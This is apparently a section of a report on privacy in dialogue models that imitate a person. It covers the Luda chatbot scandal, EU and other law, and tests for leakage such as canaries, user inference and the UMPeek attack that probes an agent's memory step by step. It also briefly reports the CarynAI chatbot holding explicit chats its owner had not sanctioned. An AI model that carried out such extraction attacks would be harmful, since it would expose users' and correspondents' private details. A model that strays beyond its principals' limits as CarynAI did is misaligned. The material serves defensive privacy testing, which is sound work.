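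The Korea Times (2021) reported that personal details, including names, addresses and bank account numbers, soon appeared in Luda's replies. Users made similar complaints in Bu's report, *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*. Some also said that when they told Luda an ex-lover's pet name, it began to mimic a similar tone.

The story about pet names rests only on users' accounts, but the design makes it plausible. Software that picks a stored reply to suit the incoming message will tend to favour conversations containing the same rare words, and a pet name may appear in only one couple's messages. If so, the pet name acts as a user ID in a shared model and selects one person's replies, although nobody built the system to do this.

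Scatter Lab disputed much of this. It told Bu that it had removed names, phone numbers, addresses, numerals and English text from the data. Its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, later said in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* (Chae, 2021) that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were "either manipulated or mosaics". The regulator's finding concerned the training data, while Kim was talking about the database, so the two accounts may describe different files. Still, a filter that removes digits and English letters will miss a name or street written in Korean script.

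Private messages can also leak through test files, even when a builder guards the model closely. From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab posted AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, along with 1,431 KakaoTalk messages. These contained 22 given names and 34 place names, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. The company admitted to Cho, in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy*, that the files were internal test samples and that its automatic filter had missed some real names.

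### What the users had agreed to

The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the uses of people's data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent. The regulator rejected this because users could not have foreseen from those words that their private messages would go into a chatbot. It concluded that the company had used the data beyond the purpose it was collected for. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) adds that the regulator doubted users had agreed to any new service that might reveal their conversations to other people, a concern that applies directly to personalised dialogue models.

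Civic groups also objected to the form of the consent. Choi reports in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that the groups argued Korean law requires separate consent for each item, so a line reading "by logging in, you agree" could not be enough.

Park, a lawyer, is more sympathetic to companies because they often don't know what they will build when they collect data, and can hardly go back to everyone once they do. So they write a vague purpose, which the regulator then finds invalid. He also thinks they can't easily fix the problem by removing personal details, because finding all of them in free text is very hard in practice. He argues that the law should not punish a company that misses some without intent or gross negligence, and he wants legislation that spells out fair uses of data. His argument has some force for a company with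 600,000 users, but much less for someone who builds a model of one person, since that builder knows the purpose from the start and can contact the people concerned.

### The fine, the lawsuit and the relaunch

On 28 April 2021 the regulator imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) on Scatter Lab for eight violations. Jo's article in the Asia Business Daily, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, divides the sum into 55.5 million and 47.8 million won and lists several violations that had little to do with artificial intelligence. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, handled information about people's sex lives without separate consent, and kept the data of members who had left. The penalties come to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of 600,000 users.

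On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled against Scatter Lab in a suit brought by a group of users, as Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records. Scatter Lab had argued that it had pseudonymised the data well enough, by replacing or removing what identified people, and that training the chatbot was scientific research, which needs no consent. The court rejected both arguments. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won and that the company appealed. Even the lowest award is more than 500 times the regulator's penalty per user.

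Scatter Lab expanded its deletion offer within days of the scandal. On 13 January 2021, it offered to delete database entries only for users who asked, but not the models trained on them. Two days later, it promised to discard the whole database and the deep learning models trained on it, The Korea Times (2021) reported.

Kim told Chae that, for the new version, the company rewrote the terms of Science of Love, asked users for consent again and removed identifying details under outside review. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that Luda 2.0, which opened on 27 October 2022, writes its replies with a generative model, and that the company blocks it from using sentences that people wrote. Scatter Lab reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%, but gave no separate figure for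 replies that contained personal details. Dropping the response database ended the routine reuse of real messages, but leaks are still possible because a generative model can memorise text it has trained on.

### From a crowd to one person

Luda was an invented student whose replies were sentences written by a great many women, and nobody who chatted with it thought they had reached a particular one of them. The case matters for personalised dialogue models because they use the same raw material, private chats that one party handed over, and because a model with retrieval draws on one named person's messages as Luda drew on a database of many women's. A leak from such a model is also worse in one respect, because someone who gets a street address from Maya's model can guess that it belongs to Maya or a friend of hers, whereas someone who got one from Luda had to work out whose it was.

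The case offers less guidance on correspondents. The 600,000 users' conversations included messages from many people who had never opened either app. Cho names the missing consent of users' partners as one of the main issues in the scandal, but none of the violations listed by the Asia Business Daily specifically concerns those partners. The published reasoning deals with what the apps' own users had agreed to. A builder should not read the decision as permission to use correspondents' messages whenever the target person has signed a proper consent form.

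### Consent to a copy and control over it

Even a person who fully consents to being imitated can lose control of what the chatbot says. In 2023 Caryn Marjorie, an American influencer, worked with the company Forever Voices to launch CarynAI, a voice chatbot that talked to her fans as her for a dollar a minute. She publicised it and earned money from it. Within weeks it was having sexually explicit conversations with subscribers. Marjorie said that nobody had programmed it to do so and that her team was trying to stop it.

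CarynAI spoke with a cloned voice, but the same thing could happen in text. Marjorie had agreed to the product, but it then produced sentences that no one had approved. Listeners could easily take them for her own views or wishes, a risk of accurate copies that McIlroy-Young and colleagues had warned about. An agreement with a target person should therefore cover the model's behaviour as well as the data. It should name the subjects the model must avoid, let the person test the model before launch, and let them switch it off without first proving a breach of contract. It should also settle who keeps the model and the chat logs if the company closes or changes owners.

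### Data-protection law

Data-protection law protects the messages a builder would use to copy someone's conversational style, though it contains no right to the style itself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, partly because they can reflect how the candidate thinks. The same reasoning fits the texts a person sends to friends.

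The finished model can be personal data too. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board concluded, for example, that a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it cannot count as anonymous. It would be hard to argue that an adapter trained to write like Maya is different, so a company that deletes her messages but keeps the adapter probably still holds her data.

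An organisation that builds such a model in the EU needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Consent is the obvious one, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. But consent is a weak basis when an employer asks an employee, who may fear the consequences of refusing, and this is a serious problem for a firm that wants a model of a departing colleague. The firm could rely on its legitimate interests instead, but it must then weigh them against the interests of everyone in the data, including correspondents who wrote in confidence. Data about health or sex life, such as Maya's remark about physiotherapy, falls under the stricter Article 9, which usually means the organisation needs explicit consent.

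Article 5 separately requires that an organisation that has collected data for one purpose cannot freely use it for an incompatible one. Staff write emails to get work done, so an employer who later trains a model on those emails to imitate the writer faces much the same objection as Scatter Lab did over "new service development".

Correspondents also have rights. Under Article 14, an organisation that gets Tom's data from Maya must normally tell him within a month, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. He can ask for a copy of the data it holds about him, though not at the expense of other people's rights, and in many circumstances he can have it erased. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes similar rights under South Korean law, including access, deletion and withdrawal of consent. An operator can honour such requests only if it knows which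 of Tom's messages went into which file.

The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activity, which can include private correspondence. Someone who builds a model of a late parent on a home computer and talks to it alone is probably exempt. They would probably lose the exemption by putting the model online for anyone to use, since the Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data to an unlimited audience is not a household activity. A company that supplies the software and stores the messages must comply with the GDPR even if its customer is exempt.

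The dead have no rights under the GDPR, although member states may make rules for them. The parent's correspondents are mostly still alive, so they do have rights under it. The regulation may also change. On 1 July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) noted that a proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the EU's legislative process.

### The EU AI Act

The GDPR governs the data that goes into a model, and the EU AI Act adds duties about the model's output. Article 50 of the Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's definition of a deep fake covers only "image, audio or video content" made or altered with AI that resembles something real, such as a person or a place, and that people could wrongly take for genuine. Because the definition excludes text, a fake voice message from Maya can fall under it, but the same words in a text message cannot.

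Style has some bearing on the definition of a deep fake. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include AI-generated music that resembles an existing artist's individual style among their examples of deep fakes, and list behaviour as one of the personal characteristics that a deep fake can copy. A person's manner can therefore matter in images, audio or video, but not in text. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

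A separate labelling rule for text covers only AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule might cover a politician's newspaper columns written by a model, but it does not cover a private message asking someone for a loan.

The most important duty for a personalised dialogue model is in Article 50(1), which covers systems that interact directly with people. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the start of the interaction. The duty does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. That exception would hardly cover a good copy of Maya writing from Maya's account.

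The Commission expects AI agents that act for someone, such as those that manage correspondence, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A notice such as "This is an AI assistant replying for Maya" would cover both. An automatic reply that says "Maya here" would fail to disclose that the sender is artificial.

Article 50(1) does not require a notice if Maya reads the draft, corrects it and sends it herself, because her friend is then dealing with Maya. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review must not be used to avoid the rule. A product that lets its owner check each message but sends it anyway after ten seconds would be hard to defend. Reviewers of such a product should check what owners actually do, because a person who approves 200 drafts in five minutes has not properly reviewed them.

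Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form, unless the system only helps with standard editing or leaves the substance of the input largely unchanged. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had a grace period until 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, that the grace period never covered the duty to tell people they are talking to AI.

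Under the Commission's guidelines, a company can become a provider by, for example, modifying another company's generative system with new training data and putting it into service under its own name. An employer that fine-tunes a chatbot on a former employee's emails could fit that description. Free and open-source systems are not exempt, but the makers of free components that are not complete AI systems are. That exemption may well cover the makers of a persona skill, since the file does nothing until someone loads it into an agent.

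The Act calls anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority a deployer. People whose use is purely personal and non-professional are exempt from a deployer's duties, even if they make deep fakes and post them on social media, but the provider's duties still apply. The Act also excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. A university measuring a pass rate could therefore withhold the notice, subject to research ethics. A company testing a forthcoming product on real customers could not rely on the exclusion for pre-launch testing, because it does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

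Article 50 thus helps recipients know that a machine is writing, but it gives Maya no control over who copies her prose. A stranger could build a model of her without permission and still comply fully with Article 50(1) by disclosing at the start of every chat that the model is an AI. The Commission points out that meeting the transparency rules does not make a system lawful in other respects, so Maya's objection would have to rest on the GDPR or national law.

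### Laws on likeness and impersonation

Other laws fall broadly into two groups. Likeness laws protect a person's recognisable features, usually face, voice and name. Impersonation laws forbid posing as someone else, whatever features the impostor copies. Text in another person's style tends to fall outside likeness laws, but it can easily break an impersonation law.

| Law or proposal | What it covers | Does it protect a way of writing? |
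|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) impersonation rule, in force since April 2024 | Posing as a government body or a business, or as one of their staff, in commerce | No, but it can apply to deceptive text in any style |
| FTC proposal of February 2024 | Would extend the rule to posing as any individual | No, with the same qualification |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, in advertising and on products | No |
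| California digital-replica laws, in force since January 2025 | Realistic copies of a person's voice or visual likeness | No |
| California Penal Code, section 528.5 | Credibly impersonating a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud | No, but it can apply to text |
| NO FAKES Act, a US federal bill as introduced in April 2025 | Realistic digital replicas of voice or visual likeness | No |
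| Danish copyright bill, as the government published it in 2025 | Realistic digital imitations of physical characteristics such as appearance and voice | No |
| Chinese Civil Code | Name, likeness and voice, among other personal rights | No |
| Chinese draft measures on human-like AI services, December 2025 | Services that simulate human personality and communication style and interact emotionally with users | No, although they regulate services that imitate one |

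The table describes each proposal as its sponsors published it on the date shown, so anyone relying on one will need to check what has happened to it since. The NO FAKES Act will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

The FTC rule is broader than its title, which mentions only government and businesses. Its definition of an officer includes employees and agents, so the rule already covers a fraudster who writes to a customer in the style of a real account manager. It doesn't cover the same fraudster posing as the manager in a purely personal message to the manager's sister, and the 2024 proposal was meant to cover such cases. The proposal would also make it unlawful to supply goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that a customer will use them for such impersonation. That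 provision would be a serious concern for a company that sold models of named people without asking about permission.

California's Penal Code is the best fit in the table for a text-only attack on a private person. It requires a real person as the victim, a credible impersonation without consent, and intent to cause one of the listed harms. An attacker who writes to Jo as Maya to get money out of her would meet all these conditions. Conversational style matters only as evidence that helps to show Jo could reasonably believe the message. Someone who builds a model of Maya out of curiosity and never sends anyone a message has not committed this offence.

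California's digital-replica laws are useful to developers of chat models that imitate a person's writing mainly as a guide to drafting contracts. One of these laws makes a contract term unenforceable if the term lets a company use a replica in place of work the person would have done, does not describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and was agreed to without a lawyer or union representing the person. That law covers only voice and likeness. McIlroy-Young and colleagues imagine a tutor whose firm keeps a model of the tutor to fill in on sick days. Such a tutor would want the same protection for text.

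The Chinese draft comes closest to covering conversational style explicitly, since it applies to services offered to the public that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles in text and other media. It places duties on providers, mostly to protect users. For example, it forbids services that simulate the relatives of elderly users. It gives the person whose style a service copies no right to forbid the copying. China's Civil Code protects name, likeness and voice, so if someone turns a colleague's messages into a persona skill, the colleague has a clearer complaint about the use of the messages, under the country's Personal Information Protection Law, than about the resemblance.

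Copyright can protect the wording of an original message, which matters when a retrieval system repeats a correspondent's sentences. It does not protect style, so it does not cover a new sentence that sounds like Maya but copies none of hers. Park identifies another legal risk in reproducing protected works during training, an issue Korean copyright law did not expressly resolve in 2021.

### What to settle, in order

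Steps 1 to 6 come before anyone collects a message, and the rest come before the model sends one.

1. Write down what the model is for and who will receive its messages. If a searchable archive or an ordinary assistant would do the job, build that instead.
2. Ask the target person for permission for that use, in words that would let them predict what the model will do. If they are alive and have not agreed, refuse the project. If they have died, look for any wishes they left and find out who may decide under local law.
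3. Agree on the model's limits, including forbidden subjects, whether it may send messages without review, when the permission ends, and who can switch the model off.
4. List the correspondents. Ask those whose messages you want to use, and leave out anyone who refuses or doesn't reply.
5. Identify the legal basis for each group of people, the notices they must receive, and any data about health, sex life or children. Do not rely on the household exception if a company will hold the messages or if strangers will use the model.
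6. Choose a design that lets you carry out a deletion request, and keep a record of which messages go into which training set, archive and backup.
7. Remove private facts about other people from the target person's own messages, then have someone read a sample by hand. Check test files and code repositories as carefully as the main dataset.
8. Test the model for leakage and impersonation, and let the target person question it before anyone else does.
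9. Decide whether a person will really review every message. If not, have the model identify itself as an AI and name the person it is acting for in its first message to each recipient.
10. Give recipients and correspondents an address for complaints, and name the employee who must answer them.
11. Ask for permission again if the purpose or the audience changes. Permission to draft Maya's emails does not cover selling access to her model.

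## Testing what the model reveals about the person

A builder who has permission and has chosen a design still needs to know what the finished model reveals about the person. Researchers have developed five main kinds of test, which assume attackers with different levels of access to the model. Some attackers can read the probability the model assigns to any text they choose, while others can only send messages and read the replies. Most published results come from shared models or assistants with a stored memory, so a reviewer has to judge how well each result applies to a model of one person.

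### Planting secrets in the training messages

The most direct test is whether a model can repeat a private detail word for word. Real secrets work poorly for this because nobody has a full list of them and a model can guess some details, such as a common surname. The tester therefore invents secrets, such as "my locker code is 2893", adds them to the training messages, trains the model and tries to get it to repeat them. Researchers call these planted secrets canaries.

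In *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017), Henderson, Sinha and colleagues ran an early version of this test on a dialogue model. They took 10,000 pairs of messages and replies from chats about the Ubuntu operating system and added 10 pairs of their own, each with a five-word message as the key and a five-word reply as the secret. They trained a simple network on all the pairs. When they entered the keys, the network produced the secrets with nearly 100% accuracy. Secrets made of words from the chats were harder to extract.

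This was a small shared model, and the attacker had to know the exact key. In real chats, though, an attacker could guess many of the keys, such as "What's the door code again?", which many people have texted to a friend.

Counting exact repeats misses a model that has only partly learned a secret. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a finer measure, called exposure, and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting text in emails. The tester gives the model the words that led up to the secret, calculates how probable the model makes every possible value, and finds where the true one ranks:

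exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so the scores run as follows:

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
| 100 | 13.3 − 6.6 = 6.6 (after rounding) |
| 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

A model that has learned nothing about a code will rank it roughly at random, with a 1 in 100 chance of placing it in the top 100. A score of 6.6 bits on one secret could therefore be luck, but a median of 6.6 bits across 50 secrets is very unlikely to be. Testers should also score some codes they never planted, as a control.

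Exposure can detect a leak before an attacker could use it, because a code can rank first among the candidates and still not appear in a reply. The test also requires probabilities for thousands of candidates. A builder or a thief with the model's files can calculate these, but someone chatting with the model usually can't. Testers should therefore report exact recovery alongside exposure.

### How the set-up changes the score

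*Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that exposure depends heavily on how the tester plants the secrets. The researchers fine-tuned recent open models on tasks such as rewriting emails and sorting bank customers' queries. In the banking task, each planted reply contained a customer's name and four-digit code.

Exposure depended most on whether the customer's message also contained the code. When it did, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 repetitions, because the model had learned to copy the code from the message. When the researchers blanked out the code in the message, median exposure reached the 13.3-bit ceiling by 16 repetitions.

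Both situations occur in ordinary chats. If Tom writes "I'm at 12 Mill Road now" and Maya answers "12 Mill Road, got it", a model trained on her replies can copy the address from his message. If Tom asks where she lives and she tells him, the model can give the address only if it has memorised it. Testers should therefore plant most of their secrets in replies to messages that don't contain them. Copying might also reduce memorisation in Panza if the instruction generated for an email repeats the email's private details. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not test such a system.

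A secret's score also depends on when it appears in training, and the direction of the effect depends on the size of the training steps. In the banking task, when the steps stayed the same size, secrets that appeared eight times scored 3.7 bits if they came early and 13.3 if they came late. When the steps shrank over the course of training, as they do in many standard recipes, early secrets scored 8.8 bits and late ones 1.3. Scores also varied with how often the other planted secrets appeared. Codes that appeared four times scored 3.4 bits when every code appeared four times, but reached the maximum score in runs that mixed different numbers of repetitions.

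An exposure score therefore describes particular secrets in a particular training run. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn against treating low scores as a general privacy guarantee, and they doubt that abstract facts about a person behave exactly like codes. For example, a model could reveal the fact of Tom and Jo's separation in many wordings, and exposure would measure only the one the tester chose.

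### Memorisation in LoRA adapters

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report mixed results on how much LoRA adapters reveal of their training text. In the most reassuring one, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, either adjusting every weight or training only a LoRA adapter. They then ran a plagiarism detector on 1,000 passages written by each model. When every training text appeared 20 times in the training data, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half of the passages from the fully fine-tuned model and in almost none from the LoRA model.

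However, the attack started each passage from an empty prompt, and someone who wanted Maya's secrets would begin with a leading question. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues used a more targeted attack in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). They trained adapters with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that needs less memory, to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. People's names appeared only in the summaries, which were the model's input, and never in the plans. Similarly, when a builder trains a model to write only the target person's replies, correspondents' messages appear only in the input.

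The attacker gave the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the records, plus the name's first letter. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters completed the name correctly 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards. Those completions covered only 15 different names both before and after, so the increase came from repeated names. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters completed fewer names after fine-tuning than before.

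The researchers also counted every completion that matched any name in the records, even if it was the wrong name. The smaller model produced 9,638 matches before training on the records and 11,754 afterwards, so most of the matches must have come from guessing common names. A tester who doesn't compare the results with the base model's will mistake many of these guesses for leaks.

In the same study, the number of times a name appeared in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the attack extracted it, so a correspondent Maya seldom mentions could still be exposed. Raising the adapter's rank eightfold left the total number of extractions unchanged but exposed more distinct names.

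A small adapter file can also be a privacy risk. The rank-8 adapter for Llama 3 described earlier takes about 6.8 MB, while 10,000 text messages of 50 characters each take about 0.5 MB. The adapter is large enough to hold all the messages, but that doesn't mean it does. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) treats adapters as storage. Its experiments test whether an adapter returns a particular text for each unique key, and they count recall as exact only if the most probable continuation matches that text.

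None of these studies trained an adapter on one person's messages and then tried to extract private facts from it. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) also reports that earlier research was sparse and covered only centralised training. The risk could be higher for per-user models than for the models in these experiments, because a builder with only 75 emails may train on them many times, and each pass repeats every secret in them.

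Builders can fill much of this gap, since an adapter takes minutes to train. They can train a test copy on the same messages with planted secrets added, attack it, and then delete it. Using a separate copy keeps the invented facts out of the real model. The result applies to the training recipe, so builders should repeat the test whenever they change the base model, the number of passes or the data.

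### Detecting whose messages a model trained on

User inference is an attack that uses a few of a person's texts to decide whether a model trained on that person's data. The answer can itself be private, for instance if a company fine-tuned the model only on texts by people with a rare disease. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, designed an attack that works even if the attacker has none of the texts used in training, but it requires access to the model's probabilities.

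The attacker compares the model with a reference model that has not trained on the person, often the public base model. For *m* texts, the score is:

T = (1/m) × Σ [ ln p_model(text) − ln p_reference(text) ]

Subtracting the reference corrects for texts that any model would find easy to predict, such as "happy birthday!" Here is the calculation for three of Maya's texts, with invented numbers:

| Text | ln p, fine-tuned model | ln p, reference model | Difference |
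|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −40 | −46 | 6 |
| 2 | −55 | −58 | 3 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | 0 |

The average, T, is 3, so the fine-tuned model typically makes Maya's texts about 20 times (e³) more probable. If people outside the training data rarely score above 2, the attacker will conclude that the model was trained on Maya's messages.

Kandpal and colleagues tested this on small shared models fine-tuned on emails from 136 Enron senders, comments from 5,194 Reddit users, or articles from 2,839 news sites. They reported AUROC, the chance that a random participant scores higher than a random outsider, where 50% is no better than guessing. The attack reached 88% on the emails, 66% on the news sites and 56% on Reddit. With one email per person, the attack still reached 73%.

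The researchers explain these differences with a simplified model of the attack. Let α be the share of the training data that comes from one person, and let D_u and D_rest be the probability distributions of that person's texts and everyone else's. The expected score then lies between two limits:

ln α + KL(D_u ‖ D_rest) < expected T ≤ α × χ²(D_u ‖ D_rest)

KL and χ² are standard measures of how far apart two distributions are. The upper limit is near zero for someone who supplies little of the data and writes like everyone else, so the attack can't detect them. Someone with an unusual style is easier to detect, and a personalised dialogue model has to capture that style. Even a small habit can make someone easier to detect. When the researchers added the same 10-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments, like an email signature, AUROC rose from 56% to 65%.

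The 88% figure greatly overstates how well the method would work for an attacker who needs to avoid false accusations. On the Enron emails, with a threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of outsiders, the method identified just 4.4% of participants. With a threshold that flagged 5% of outsiders, it identified 27.9%. These percentages are rough because there were only 136 senders in total.

Maya's model is already known to have been trained on her messages, but Tom could use this attack to check whether it was also trained on his. A thief with an unlabelled adapter could work out whom it imitates by scoring texts from various people until one person's stood out. Kandpal and colleagues tested neither case.

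*LoRA-Leak* (2025) provides the closest evidence on adapters. It studies membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a text tries to determine whether it was in the training data. The paper tests fifteen attacks across three language models and three tasks, and five of the attacks use the original base model as a reference. Even under cautious training settings, AUROC reached 0.775, or 77.5% on the scale above. Builders of per-user adapters often start from a public base model, which an attacker can download for free and use as the reference. However, the adapters in *LoRA-Leak* learned tasks from ordinary datasets, so the figure doesn't show how easily an attacker could determine whether one of Maya's texts was in the training data.

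### Inferring attributes from vectors and hidden states

As a language model processes a message, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. An operator might keep these after deleting the message, or send them to another company, assuming that nobody can read them. A tester can check that assumption by training a second, smaller model to predict personal attributes from the hidden states.

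In *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, Li, Song and Fan (2022) tested what a shared GPT-2 chatbot reveals about a speaker. They had fine-tuned the chatbot on PersonaChat, a public collection of conversations in which each speaker has a short list of personal facts. The attacker's model, a small two-layer network, took the chatbot's final hidden state for a single utterance and chose among 4,332 facts, such as "I am a vegan". It was right 37.59% of the time, compared with 0.72% for always guessing the most common fact.

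Many of the correct answers were close to what the speaker had just written. For example, the network picked "I am a vegan" for the line "Cool, I am a vegan", which anyone could have learned by reading the line itself. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states can be about as sensitive as the messages behind them, but it gives little evidence of whether they reveal things a person never wrote. The attacker in the experiment also had thousands of labelled examples from the same collection, which a real attacker would have to find or make.

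*Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack on embeddings, the vectors that software uses to search text by meaning. The attack uses a language model to reconstruct a text from its embedding, then infers the person's attributes from that text. It needs no training data from the target. Accuracy rose with larger attack models and more expressive embeddings. Retrieval systems may store an embedding of every message in the archive, so an operator should protect those embeddings as carefully as the messages.

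Neither study tested a user vector, which might reveal traits that no single message does because it draws on everything the person contributed to training. Li, Galley and colleagues did not measure how accurately an attacker could infer age or gender from the Speaker Model's vectors.

An operator could measure what the vectors reveal with a few hundred willing users. The users would state their age group, for instance, and the operator would train a small classifier to predict it from most of their vectors, then test it on the rest. The operator would compare the classifier's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common group. If 70% of the users are under 30, a classifier that is right 72% of the time has learned almost nothing from the vectors. The operator could test adapters the same way by treating each adapter's weights as one long vector, although a classifier would probably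 need many more people to learn from millions of weights.

### Linking descriptions from separate conversations

A written description of how someone behaves can identify them even if it contains no names or private facts. Suppose Maya uses her own name at work and a pseudonym in a support group. If software writes a description of her from each set of messages, a close match between the two descriptions could reveal that the same person wrote both sets.

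Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* with 147 people who had each had at least two conversations with an AI assistant. For each conversation, their software separately summarised what the user wanted and how they behaved, such as whether they gave all their requirements at once or added them gradually. The test used only the behaviour summaries. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini received one person's summary and had to choose which of four others described the same person.

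| What GPT-5.4 mini compared | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Descriptions from an untrained generator | 38.78% |
| Full conversations | 44.22% |
| Descriptions from the best trained generator | 51.02% |

The researchers trained the generator to write descriptions that help a simulator reproduce a user's behaviour, and better identification was a side effect. One likely reason is that the description keeps the user's consistent habits, while a full conversation is mostly about its topic, which changes from one chat to the next. Builders who improve a description to get a closer likeness should therefore expect it to make the person easier to identify.

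The gap between 44.22% and 51.02% is 10 people out of 147, so it could be partly due to chance. All the methods did clearly better than guessing, but they had only four candidates to choose from. An attacker searching thousands of accounts would make far more false matches unless something else narrowed the list. The participants were also writing instructions to an assistant, and people may be easier or harder to recognise when they write to friends.

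These results come from written descriptions that a generator produced from each conversation, with no adapter or user vector for any individual, so they are most relevant to operators who store such descriptions and consider them anonymous once the names are removed. Before sharing any, an operator can generate two descriptions per person from conversations in different months and measure how often a language model matches them, using as many candidates as a real attacker would face.

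### Reading a hidden profile from an agent's choices

A system can also reveal a stored fact without stating it. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf and keep a memory of that user. The attacker in their study is someone the agent is supposed to talk to, such as a business contact. This person can send ordinary requests and read the replies, but can't see the memory or ask about it.

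Their attack, UMPeek, works like this:

1. The attacker sends a request that leaves something open, for example by asking for a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the agent suggests vegetarian places, the attacker notes that the user may be vegetarian.
2. The attacker repeats the request to see whether the agent makes the same choice again.
3. The attacker switches to a different task that also leaves diet open, such as ordering catering. A vegetarian order supports the guess, and a meat-heavy one counts against it.
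4. The attacker sends up to 16 follow-ups in all, choosing each one to settle whatever is still uncertain, and keeps only the guesses that the agent's choices support and never contradict.

The researchers scored the attack with F1, which combines precision (the share of the attacker's claims that are right) and recall (the share of the true facts that the attacker finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

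An attacker who makes many guesses can have high recall but will score poorly overall. In one comparison, a rival attack had a recall of 0.450 but a precision of only 0.113, which gives an F1 of about 0.18.

UMPeek scored 0.619 across four benchmarks and three memory systems, while the best of seven other attacks scored 0.100. Most of the difference came from choosing the follow-up questions carefully. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, the full attack scored 0.651, and a fixed list of about as many questions scored 0.281. The text of the first reply alone scored 0.003, so a reviewer who asks only one question per topic would miss almost everything this attack finds.

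Li, Xiao and colleagues then tested commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with 20 stored facts on each and at most three requests per fact. UMPeek averaged 0.500, against 0.180 for the best alternative. They also tested 25 agents running on OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and every agent's first reply contained a choice that matched the stored preference. The researchers had selected facts they knew the systems had kept, so these results don't show how often a service stores something private.

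The users were also artificial in much of this work. The commercial tests and one of the four benchmarks used histories from *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 1,000 software-generated personas and their chats. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that a chatbot can't answer correctly without knowing the user's history. That makes sense in a test of personalisation, but it means a good answer to any of these questions depends on something about the user. Many everyday messages give an attacker much less information.

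These agents act for a user and do not write in the user's voice, but the method carries over easily to a model that does. An attacker could invite Maya's model to go hiking, then to a film, then to a dance class. If it accepts only the film, the attacker can guess that she has an injury, even if a filter has removed "knee" and "physio" from every reply. UMPeek ignores surface style when it gathers evidence, so it would miss what a model that copies Maya closely might also reveal through its tone, for instance by turning curt whenever someone mentions a particular colleague.

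### Why a clean result on one test does not clear the others

Each of these tests detects a different trace of the person, and a model can contain one without the others. Suppose a shared model has memorised Maya's alarm code from a single message but has learned nothing else about how she writes. Her other texts are then no more probable under this model than under the reference, so T is about 0 and user inference does not detect her data. The code's exposure could still be 13.3 bits. A model that has learned her style but no codes would give a T above 0 and a low exposure for the code.

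A change can also improve one score while leaving the underlying information in place. Li, Xiao and colleagues cite an experiment in which an assistant stored short summaries of key facts about its user. Exact extraction of planted secrets fell by 64–76%, but the assistant could still recall nearly everything it needed for personalisation. An operator who ran only the planted-secret test would see a large improvement, even though the summaries keep the facts that UMPeek looks for.

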